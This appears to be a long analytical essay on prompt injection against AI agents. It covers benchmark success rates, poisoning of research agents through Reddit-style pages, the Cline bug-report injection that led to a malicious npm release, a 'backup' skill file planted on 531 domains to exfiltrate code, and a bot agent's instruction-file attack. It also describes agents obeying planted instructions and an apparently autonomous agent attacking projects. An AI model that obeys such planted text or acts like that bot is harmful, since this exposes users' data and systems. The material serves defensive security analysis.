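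Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, which come from public competitions, succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Fable 5.1 had no safeguards specific to injection, and the attacks did not adapt to it. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and screen control but has no separate category for browsing. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time in screen control and 0.3% in coding, and never succeeded in tool use.

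A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these results suggest. The single-attempt rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, and in nearly a quarter of those runs an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answered because another safety filter had redirected the request. Anthropic also explains that models do worse on the benchmark if competitors could attack them directly, since those attacks are tailored to them, so it reports only models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real attacker can practise on Fable 5.1 as much as they like.

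OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates per attempt from August 2026. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77%. The indirect rate is close to the 3.1% that Gray Swan measured for the same model with one attempt, which is some evidence that the two tests measure a similar thing. OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

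Buyers can't easily compare companies on this basis. In VentureBeat's comparison from the time of Opus 4.8, OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks delivered through connected apps, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x. A fair comparison would hold everything except the model constant. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes such a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, in which the attacker adapts to each model and the tester changes one variable at a time. Published results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of the model's system card.

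### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

An attacker can also mislead a browsing agent without giving it any instruction. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run dozens of searches and combine the results into a report with citations. The researchers found that, on some topics, different questions kept leading agents to the same few pages, often Reddit threads or YouTube videos that anyone can comment on. An attacker could therefore influence a report from one page, despite the number of searches.

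In one study, researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content. For each agent, at least ten of the topics had a page from such a site that came up for several questions. An attacker can find these pages by running searches, without knowing what any user will ask.

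To test the attack without adding false content to the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words praising a made-up product or business to the snippet from one page. With one snippet altered, the agents received it in 57% to 76% of runs, and in 38% to 51% of those runs the report named the made-up product or business. For Co-STORM, 31% of all reports named it. The paper's abstract gives the 38% to 51% as a share of all reports, which overstates the effect.

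The researchers also inserted text into full Reddit threads, where it made up at most 4% of the content. Reports still named the invention in 30% to 53% of the runs in which the agent saw it. The rate varied widely by topic. Once an agent had seen it, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in at least two-thirds of the reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The rate also depended on the agent's design. OmniThink was the most resistant, apparently because it uses only the passages most similar to the section it is writing.

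All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and a stronger one might give less weight to a product that only one comment mentions. The researchers also chose topics where people value advice from other users, so the results don't apply to research in general. They didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have required posting false claims on real sites. In their count of citations, Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% from user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, so the exposure of commercial agents may vary widely.

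People appear to be trying this already. After news of the research appeared, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that someone was attacking the forum and changed its rules. The researchers then simulated the attack with 460 supplement questions adapted from such forums, and a single altered page got Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

In the researchers' tests, removing user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple detectors missed much of the poisoned text. One comment can reach everyone who asks about the topic without spreading from one agent to another. Because different agents often retrieve the same pages, it can also reach users of several products. Co-STORM and STORM, for example, had 37 recurring pages in common.

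### Low rates and many users

Attack success rates have fallen to about 1% or less for the best models, even with several attempts. But browser agents read an enormous number of pages, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with every attempt. The number of people compromised also depends on the share of pages that are hostile, which no system card measures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people each have an agent read 20 pages a day, and that one page in a million is hostile. The agents then meet 200 attacks a day. If 0.1% of these succeed, about 73 people are compromised in a year. If one page in 100,000 is hostile and 1% of attacks succeed, the number is 7,300.

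Even in the worse case, an individual user's risk is less than one in a thousand per year, which many people would accept for a useful assistant. It would be less acceptable to a bank or a browser company that has to deal with all 7,300 cases. Attackers will also write more hostile pages if the pages are profitable, and they can go directly to valuable targets by email or private message. The compromises would not be spread evenly over the year, because users of the same product share its flaws until the developer fixes them.

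Falling success rates matter even more for cascades, because of the threshold at a reproduction number of one. Suppose that a compromised agent messages 100 contacts and that five of them have agents that will read the message. At a success rate of 31%, the figure for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, each compromised agent would compromise 1.55 others on average, and the attack would spread. At 1%, it would compromise 0.05, and the attack would die out almost at once. Even if every contact had such an agent, the number would only just reach one. (This assumes that the test results carry over to messages from friends, which an agent may trust more than a web page.)

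The best current models, with their safeguards on, probably could not sustain a worm of this kind, although they could still suffer many separate compromises. I am much less confident that the same is true of the products whose developers never answered LayerX.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a compromise spreading from one user to others through browser agents. The disclosures do show each part of such a cascade, including a message that takes control of an agent, an agent that can send messages, and a memory that preserves the attacker's instructions. In each disclosure, researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems, and the compromise did not spread beyond them.

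## Attacks and incidents seen in use

In early 2026, an outsider attacked Cline, an open-source coding agent, and appears to have used a planted instruction to get software onto strangers' computers. Developers had installed Cline's code editor extension about five million times, and it is also available as a command-line program through the package registry npm. The two main accounts are *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, and *Post-mortem* (2026), by the company behind Cline.

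### From a bug report to 4,000 downloads

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 sorted new bug reports. They let the agent run shell commands and turned off the Claude Code action's check on who started the workflow, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent. The workflow also copied the title of each bug report straight into the prompt. Cline has since compared this setup to giving every GitHub user a shell.

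Khan found the flaw within days. He reported it on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up by email on January 8, messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18, and emailed again on February 7, but received only a ticket number. He published the details on February 9, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials.

Someone apparently used Khan's tests against the Cline project before he published his findings. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, pieced the events together from public archives of GitHub activity. On January 28 (UTC), an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation copied the Cline project. Twelve minutes later it filed a bug report on the real project with hostile instructions in the title. It closed the report after about five minutes, changed the title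 to "user error", and filed more tests over the next three days. The wording copied tests that Khan had run on his own copy of Cline, which anyone could see, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found them there.

On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a catalogue of editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but it had not replaced the exposed npm token. Its staff had deleted the wrong token, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

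At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of the command-line program. One added instruction made the package also install OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues attacked in the AgentWorm experiment. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. But the release stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token.

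The altered version had about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, which is roughly Cline's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to February 17, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to do anything unusual. The download count doesn't equal the number of victims, because security scanners and build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly. But some of the downloads did lead to installations, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

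### Five transfers of trust

To get from a bug report to users' computers by this route, the attack had to pass through five points where one part of the system trusted another. The evidence is much stronger for some of these points than for others.

1. From public text to the agent. The workflow gave Claude a stranger's title as part of its own instructions. The archives confirm that the attacker filed the hostile bug report. When Khan tried similar titles on his copy, Claude ran the planted program every time, but no public log shows what it did on the real project.
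2. From the agent to the shared cache. The sorting workflow could not change Cline's code or read its publishing tokens. It could, however, write to the same cache as the release workflows, and GitHub had recently changed its rules in a way that made it quick to push out genuine files and substitute others. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly runs failed in a way that matches the traces of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published. Someone probably did tamper with the cache, but Khan calls it unclear whether they got in through the agent.
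3. From the cache to the release workflow. The workflow that published a test version every night loaded the stored files and ran them. The odd failures happened in this workflow, which is good evidence that it loaded the altered files.
4. From the release workflow to the publishing token. The nightly workflow held tokens for npm and for two catalogues of editor extensions, and the same tokens could publish the main product. Nobody has published direct evidence of the theft. People infer it from the tampering, the anonymous email and the later use of the npm token.
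5. From the token to users. The registry npm accepted the token as proof that the upload came from Cline, and users' computers accepted what npm supplied. Cline confirms this step, and outside analysts found the altered package on npm.

Published accounts differ on how firmly they connect the fifth step to the first. The Hacker News describes the full chain and says this is exactly what happened, and Bargury has "high confidence" in it. Cline's more careful post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done through the agent and how the token was used, but not how the attacker got it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

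The injection route is still by far the most likely explanation. The hostile bug report, the signs of tampering and the use of the token came in the right order, and the anonymous email was right about npm. But it is an inference that one person did all of this. Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow eight days before the release, so any theft of the token through the agent happened earlier, while Khan was still waiting for an answer. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the release, at one point, as an attack on a newly published flaw.

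### Why the harm was low

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the release as low severity, mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service would give an attacker a lasting foothold on the computer, but Plate found that the altered release neither installed nor started that service. The rest of the package was identical to the previous version.

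Plate thinks the attack looks more like a prank than a serious operation. Bargury suspects a bug hunter proving a point, because the same account had attacked a practice project at another company, New Relic, shortly before. He still objects to the low rating and considers the breach to be of the highest severity. The disagreement is mostly about what a rating should measure. Little harm occurred, but the attacker could have used the same access to send a password stealer to everyone who installed Cline that morning.

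Cline's VS Code extension could have been a much bigger problem. Cline says that the extension "was not compromised at any point", and its audit traced every published version to an authorised run. The audit is strong evidence that nobody published a malicious version, but it can't rule out that someone stole the publishing tokens. Those tokens were in the same nightly workflow as the npm token, and the anonymous emailer claimed to have one of them. If the attacker had them by February 3, a malicious update could have gone out to five million installations in the roughly six days before Cline started replacing credentials. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a publishing token can upload directly and skip that process.

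A language model was involved only at the start. The rest depended on mistakes that security engineers have known about for years:

- Cline left a detailed report unanswered for 39 days. The attacker's bug report arrived on the 27th.
- It let a workflow that held publishing tokens reuse files from a cache that a far less trusted workflow could change.
- It used the same credentials for test versions and for the main product.
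- It had set up npm publishing with short-lived identity tokens, but Plate infers that it never turned off the older, long-lived kind.
- It deleted the wrong token and did not test whether the exposed one still worked.

Correcting almost any of these would have prevented the release as it happened. Turning off the old tokens would have blocked the February 17 upload even if every earlier step of the attack had succeeded. It would not have fully solved the problem, because an attacker who controls a release workflow may also be able to obtain the short-lived identity, as in the chain Worty and Madder described for Codex.

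The attack would also have failed if the model had ignored the hostile title, and current models resist such titles better than Opus 4.5 did. Rather than rely on that resistance, Cline removed the agent, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and now publishes to npm only with short-lived identities.

### Instructions planted on web pages

The Cline attacker targeted one project with a message written for its agent. Other attackers put instructions on web pages and wait for agents to read them. These attempts are easier to count because anyone can download the pages, but the pages don't show whether any agent followed the instructions.

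Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on December 5, 2026 that it had found the same file on 531 domains. The copies were identical to the last byte, and each was at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a page. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* (2026) summarises the finding. The file is presented as a skill for backing up software projects. It contains instructions for coding agents to copy a project's entire saved history to an outside server at the start and end of each work session and at several points in between. Saved histories often include a company's unpublished code, and sometimes passwords that a developer deleted later.

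The file has no hidden text and does not tell the agent to ignore its user. It includes sensible precautions, such as never saving secrets in the project and asking the user before changing existing settings. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would probably miss it, as with the emails that imitate routine company business. To catch the attack, the agent would have to ask whether its user wanted a backup on a server neither of them had heard of.

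The campaign is probably smaller than the number 531 implies. Of the 523 hosts with a recorded server address, 521 were in two neighbouring ranges belonging to one hosting provider, so a single operator or a shared tool probably added the file to all of them. Most of the sites were parked, newly registered or otherwise of little value, and twenty were among the million most popular sites. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the file's instructions, and it has not connected to the server. The purpose is also uncertain, because an experiment would look much the same from outside.

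Google researchers searched a far larger set of pages for phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The researchers used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and then people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

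Many of the real injections were not attacks on the reader. Some were jokes that told AI assistants to change their tone, and some asked assistants to include useful context in a summary. Others tried to make assistants recommend a business or to keep agents off the site, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, embed instructions.

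Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found several pages with instructions to delete the files on a user's computer, but thought these instructions were unlikely to work. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few had adopted the stronger techniques that researchers had published.

News reports picked up Google's figure of a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Nor did it say whether it adjusted for the size of the archive. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, so a change in size could account for the entire increase. The risk to users of browser agents depends on the share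 of pages that are hostile, which can't be calculated from this figure.

Google searched Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media, where other people have seen injections. Its search for known phrases would probably also miss a file like the one Unit 42 found, which contains none of the usual ones.

Some attackers try to get money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. Another page tried to steer agents to a donation link. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects organised tooling, though neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were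 developing tools for such attacks.

Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) reports the steepest increase, a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections over three months. The security company bases this on its detections of longer malicious texts between March and May 2026. The rise may well be real, but if Check Point gained customers or improved its detectors during those months, detections would have risen without any change in what attackers did. Without a starting number and the amount of traffic checked, readers can't use the figure to estimate the risk for any particular user. They also can't compare it with Google's 32%, which covers earlier months and public pages.

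All of these are counts of attempts. The best field evidence on whether agents comply is still Pandex's experiment with abandoned package names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, an August 2026 report on the same kind of abandoned names, describes installations inside corporate networks. These installations suggest that agents in ordinary use do follow bad guidance, at least when it comes from a supplier they have reason to trust. This evidence does not measure how often they follow instructions in an unfamiliar file on a parked domain.

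### What the records leave out

The Cline attack is unusually well documented because the project is public and Khan was already watching it, but important evidence is missing. McCarthy (2025), in a conference talk on investigating attacks through GitHub, lists the usual problems: GitHub does not log every event publicly, outside archives have gaps, and attackers and defenders often delete evidence. In Cline's case, the hostile bug report and the attacker's account both disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the report from an archive, but not the program it led to, which might have shown whether the person who filed the report also tampered with the cache.

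If the same thing happened inside a company's private pipeline, outsiders would have no archive to search. The company might not recognise it either, because an agent acts with its user's or deployer's credentials, and an ordinary log shows an authorised account doing something it had permission to do. Someone whose browser agent forwarded a few emails may likewise never find out. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what the agent read just before it acted, and that page or message may have changed since.

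Some incidents are also hidden by how people classify them. The GitHub advisory on the altered Cline release mentions a compromised token and an unwanted installation, but not an AI agent or prompt injection. Anyone who counted injection attacks by searching security advisories would miss the best-known one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) does make the connection, qualified with "reportedly". But the database relies on published reports, so it can't include incidents that nobody has written about. Its editors compiled this entry from five such reports, two of them from Cline, so it adds no independent evidence about the theft.

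Those who do publish often have something at stake. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report, and companies that have suffered a breach want to reassure their customers. Their facts can still be right. Most of what we know about Cline comes from such sources, and they agree on the main dates. What they emphasize is less reliable. StepSecurity described OpenClaw as a dangerous implant, whereas Cline wrote that it posed no security risk. Both descriptions go too far, since the program was harmless as installed but could have become dangerous if someone had started it and left it exposed.

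The public record probably misses many successful injections and overstates the number of serious attempts. We can infer little about the size of either error from the other, so the number of known incidents is a poor basis for estimating the true number.

### Has a self-copying prompt escaped the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a self-copying prompt spreading from agent to agent outside a laboratory. In the Cline attack, the altered package went from one source to many computers, which did not pass it on.

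The closest lead to a self-copying prompt in real use is Miasma, a worm that SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) dates to June 3, 2026. As the title says, it targets coding agents through projects on GitHub, but that does not establish that it is a self-copying prompt. Morris II and AgentWorm both needed a model to take in the attacker's text and pass it on. A worm can also use an agent only to start its program on a new computer, then copy itself with ordinary code and stolen passwords. A model that resists injection blocks one way in for such a worm but does not stop the copying.

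Attackers can also start with ordinary malware and use it to run agents. Snyk describes an August 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used coding agents already on the victims' computers to search for secrets. Because the malware was already running, the attackers didn't need to trick an agent to get in.

Nobody has reported a true prompt worm, but the lack of reports is better evidence against large outbreaks than against small ones. A small outbreak could easily go unnoticed. It might travel through private chats and email, where no web crawl would find it, and some of the infected agents might be asymptomatic carriers like those in the AgentWorm experiment. A fast outbreak across thousands of agents would be much harder to miss. The record is also short, since OpenClaw, the most obvious target, became popular in early 2026. Even if outbreaks happened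 at random and every one came to light, ten months without any would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 a year.

Behaviour can also spread between agents without an attacker. Reports in 2026 described OpenAI agents sharing strategies with one another on message boards. This resembles the process Wu and colleagues modelled. Training models to distrust outsiders would not prevent it, because no outsider wrote the messages.

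## What earlier supply-chain failures show

The public record of prompt injection is too short to show how far its damage could spread. Supply-chain attacks have a longer record, and they resemble the later part of the Cline attack, when the damage spread through a stolen token and automatic installation. They are evidence about agents only by analogy, and the famous cases are a biased sample because people remember disasters and forget the many bad updates that harmed almost no one. These cases can show how damage spreads and how large it can get, but not how often it happens.

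### Five failures from 2017 to 2025

| Case | Entry point | What carried the damage | Reach | Time to detection | Best loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | Update server of a Ukrainian accounting program | Automatic updates, stolen passwords, a Windows flaw | Computers in over 60 countries | Ten weeks or more for the back door, minutes for the destruction | Over $10 billion |
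| SolarWinds (2020) | The system that built a network-monitoring program | Signed updates | Up to 18,000 customers | Over eight months | $90 million in insured losses |
| CrowdStrike (2024) | A faulty update, with no attacker | Automatic updates | 8.5 million computers | Minutes | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | Salesloft's GitHub account | Customers' access tokens | Over 700 organisations | About five months | No reliable total |
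| Shai-Hulud (2025) | Package developers' accounts | Stolen publishing tokens | Over 500 packages in the first wave | About a day | $8.5 million at one company |

The American and British governments attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-filing program, to distribute malware that permanently scrambled data. Inside each network, the malware spread on its own, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found in memory. Microsoft had fixed the flaw three months earlier, but the stolen passwords also worked on computers that had the fix. According to Wired, the shipping company Maersk lost nearly its whole network because a single computer in Odesa had M.E.Doc installed. Wired also reported a White House estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage.

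At SolarWinds, the attackers changed the product during the build, so the source code that developers saw stayed clean and the company signed the altered product as genuine. The blast radius was the 18,000 customers who could have installed it. The attackers went on to break into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, fewer than one in 150 of those customers. The analytics firms BitSight and Kovrr estimated the losses, but their estimate leaves out the value of the stolen information to a foreign government.

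CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It sent out a faulty file of detection rules and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but computers that had crashed often couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could stay a version behind on the main program, but not on this kind of file. The loss estimate, from the insurance firm Parametrix, covers the Fortune 500 excluding Microsoft.

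Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat product for company websites. Customers gave it access tokens so it could store sales contacts in Salesforce, a customer database. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March 2025, later took the tokens, and in August used them to copy customers' records. They searched the records for more credentials, and Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen data. The attackers did not need to fool a language model, but the case is still the closest precedent for a compromised agent provider, because one company held working tokens for hundreds of others.

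Shai-Hulud was a worm on the package registry npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for secrets. If it found a publishing token, it released infected versions of that developer's own packages. The company Trust Wallet linked a theft of $8.5 million to a second wave of the worm in November 2025.

The worm shows how a cascade can continue even if most infections spread no further. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 computers install an infected package and one in 500 holds a token for another equally popular package, each infected package infects four more. A prompt worm that travels by message has far fewer recipients per step, so it needs a much higher success rate to keep spreading.

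### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it in their CI/CD systems, where it can often read the projects' credentials. In March 2026, attackers used it to reach LiteLLM, a program that lets other software use language models from many providers.

The weak point was a workflow that ran code proposed by strangers and gave it access to Trivy's secrets. The security company BoostSecurity had detected this weakness in November 2025. Just after midnight UTC on February 27, the account MegaGame10418 opened a pull request and closed it a minute later. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) concludes that the attacker most likely received a powerful access token within about nine minutes. Proulx's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that the token belonged to Aqua's automation account and that at least 33 workflows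 relied on it.

Trivy's maintainers disclosed the breach on March 1 and replaced some, but not all, of its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. On March 19, a group calling itself TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's ready-made workflow step, so pipelines set to use an old, trusted version ran the group's code instead. That code stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed. Aqua identified the attack after about three hours, but the workflow step remained dangerous for about twelve hours.

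One victim was the European Commission, which received the malicious version through ordinary updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attacker obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud on March 19. The first alerts came five days later. By then or soon after, the attacker had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. A different criminal group published the data on March 28.

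LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further mistakes. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing tokens. On March 24, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python software.

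PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the two compromised LiteLLM versions. It estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever release was latest. The first warning came 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package after two hours and 32 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff give 40 minutes, but PyPI is better placed to know when the upload happened. The malware might have lasted longer if its author had not made a mistake. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), the second version kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer, where someone then discovered it.

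The order of events is clear, but some of the links between them are inferred. Proulx could not establish how the attackers got back into Trivy in March. On March 24, the security company Mandiant also said it did not yet know how they had stolen the credentials, but suspected a theft outside the victim's systems (CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack* (2026)). Aqua's later finding makes the February breach the most likely source. CloudSEK also reports that one token appeared in malicious activity both around March 1 and on March 19.

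PyPI and LiteLLM's executives give the same explanation for how the compromise spread from Trivy to LiteLLM, and the timing fits. But CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the record of the job that ran Trivy, the identity of the stolen token or the login that used it. CERT-EU has "high confidence" in the link to the Commission, based on the timing, the type of key stolen and the Commission's use of the malicious version. The evidence for both links is circumstantial but strong, and better than the public evidence for the theft at Cline.

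The total damage is much less certain, and there is no reliable estimate of the cost. Mandiant knew of over 1,000 affected cloud environments on March 24 and thought there might be another 10,000. The AI company Mercor was the first confirmed victim to come forward, according to Hartman (2026). CloudSEK's figure of about 434,000 is the number of pipelines possibly exposed, not the number of victims.

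### What hackerbot-claw did

Many early reports blamed the theft at Trivy on hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) documents the account's attacks on at least seven projects between February 21 and March 2, including one at Microsoft. The account ran its own code in several of them (the article gives both four and six). In one popular project, it made six attempts over 18 hours, changing its approach, and stole a token that could be used to change the project's code. It's unclear how much a person directed the account, since the claim of autonomy comes from the account itself.

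According to Trivy audit logs reproduced by stephane-robert.info, someone was already misusing Trivy's token at midday on February 27, about 15 hours before the bot's pull request, so the pull request cannot explain the first misuse. Trivy's lead maintainer at first thought one attacker was behind both accounts. Aqua later found that the bot behaved differently from the other intruder, and ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) lists "hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy" as a false claim.

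That correction goes too far, because the bot probably did break in, although another account had done so first. The logs Sharma quotes show the bot's code running in Trivy's workflow on February 28. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a Trivy token to put a message in the bot's name on the project's front page. OpenSourceMalware notes that no one has confirmed whether TeamPCP ran the bot, so the bot may have had nothing to do with the attack in March.

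The bot tried prompt injection on only one of the seven projects. It replaced the instruction file that a Claude reviewer would load with one telling the reviewer to change the project and approve the contribution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused twice and warned the maintainers. The workflow also prevented the reviewer from editing files, so it couldn't have carried out the whole plan even if it had complied. The older Sonnet 4.5 followed hostile instruction files in both tests by Isbarov and colleagues, so the choice of model may have mattered. The bot's successes all came from ordinary flaws that let strangers run code.

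### Worms in agents' settings

TeamPCP named its worm Mini Shai-Hulud after an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, which it did not create, according to ramimac.me. Armor reports that the group published the worm's code on May 12, 2026, and that a copycat used it within a week. On May 19, a wave of the worm compromised 323 packages in the AntV family, by Hive Security's (2026) count. The worm also changed the settings of coding agents and code editors so that it would restart when a developer next used them.

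On June 3, a related worm called Miasma published 57 malicious packages on npm and also put files directly into projects on GitHub. SafeDep found that these files set five developer tools, including Claude Code, to run the worm's program automatically. Dataminr (2026) also blames Miasma for compromising 32 Red Hat packages and disabling 73 Microsoft projects, in a campaign it dates from May 29. It is unclear how soon anyone noticed the first infections, and there is no reliable estimate of the losses. The Red Hat compromise may have been avoidable, since Tenable reports that an employee's stolen credential had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks.

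According to SafeDep, the program around the model reads the settings file and starts the Miasma worm. Miasma is not a self-copying prompt, because it can start without the model following an instruction.

On July 8, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which closed a route the worm had often used. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that less than a month later, a new wave relied on the settings of coding agents and editors. Opening a project could now run a stranger's code, as installing a package had before.

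### Trusted relays and missing slack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why clean source code can still produce a malicious program. The trick works through a compiler:

1. The attacker makes the compiler recognise the login program and add a secret password to it.
2. The attacker also makes it recognise its own source code and add both tricks to any new compiler it builds.
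3. The attacker deletes the tricks from the source code. Every compiler built with the altered one still contains them.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can write all the code they use, so people trust suppliers, and an attacker needs to control only one step between the author and the user.

The attackers at SolarWinds and Trivy used a simpler version of Thompson's trick by adding malicious code during the official build. Proulx first reported that Homebrew, a software catalogue popular with Mac users, had distributed the malicious Trivy, then corrected this. Homebrew's automation had accepted the new release without anyone spotting the attack, but its users were protected because Homebrew compiles programs itself from source, and Trivy's source was clean. Thompson's full trick would have defeated that protection only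 if Homebrew's compiler had also been compromised.

Inspection has the same limit when an orchestrator sees only a sub-agent's report, as in Wang and Mannby's experiment.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and made of parts that interact in ways designers don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with too little slack for people to intervene. Perrow also warned that safety devices can add new interactions. CrowdStrike's product and Trivy were both safety devices, and LiteLLM's publishing tokens were exposed because its developers had added a security scan.

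Perrow's theory has limits as evidence. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected that its two main concepts are too vague to measure and so are easy to apply to any disaster afterwards. Perrow was also explaining accidents, whereas most of these cases had an attacker who looked for the unforeseen interaction. Tight coupling still usefully describes automatic installation. PyPI received its first warning about LiteLLM after 79 minutes, when there had probably already been tens of thousands of downloads.

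In all of these cases, a trusted intermediary passed on something harmful, and the recipients' systems accepted it automatically. Reusable credentials mattered in most of them, but CrowdStrike's faulty file didn't need any. Detection was late mainly when attackers wanted to steal without being noticed. NotPetya's victims knew within minutes because it was destructive, while SolarWinds' customers had normal service for months. An injected agent that copies data using its user's own account would probably also go unnoticed for longer, as the SolarWinds attack did.

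### Where the comparison breaks down

Prompt injection can start with text alone. NotPetya's operators had to take over a supplier's server, while Cline's attacker only had to file a bug report. This advantage is smaller in open-source software, where MegaGame10418 needed only a GitHub account and a pull request to exploit a workflow that used no AI.

A malicious update behaves much more predictably than an injection. The same code will usually do the same thing on every computer with the right configuration, whereas a model may follow an instruction once and refuse it the next time. An injection can also weaken as agents reword it along a chain. Both effects slow the spread, but only while the attack travels as text. If an injection gives an attacker a publishing token, the attack can continue as ordinary malware.

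Unreliable attacks are also harder to rule out. A company can search its computers for the exact file in a malicious LiteLLM release. But an attacker can word an injection differently for each target, so investigators may have no common text to search for. They also can't count on reproducing the attack, because the same input may fail when repeated even though it worked the first time.

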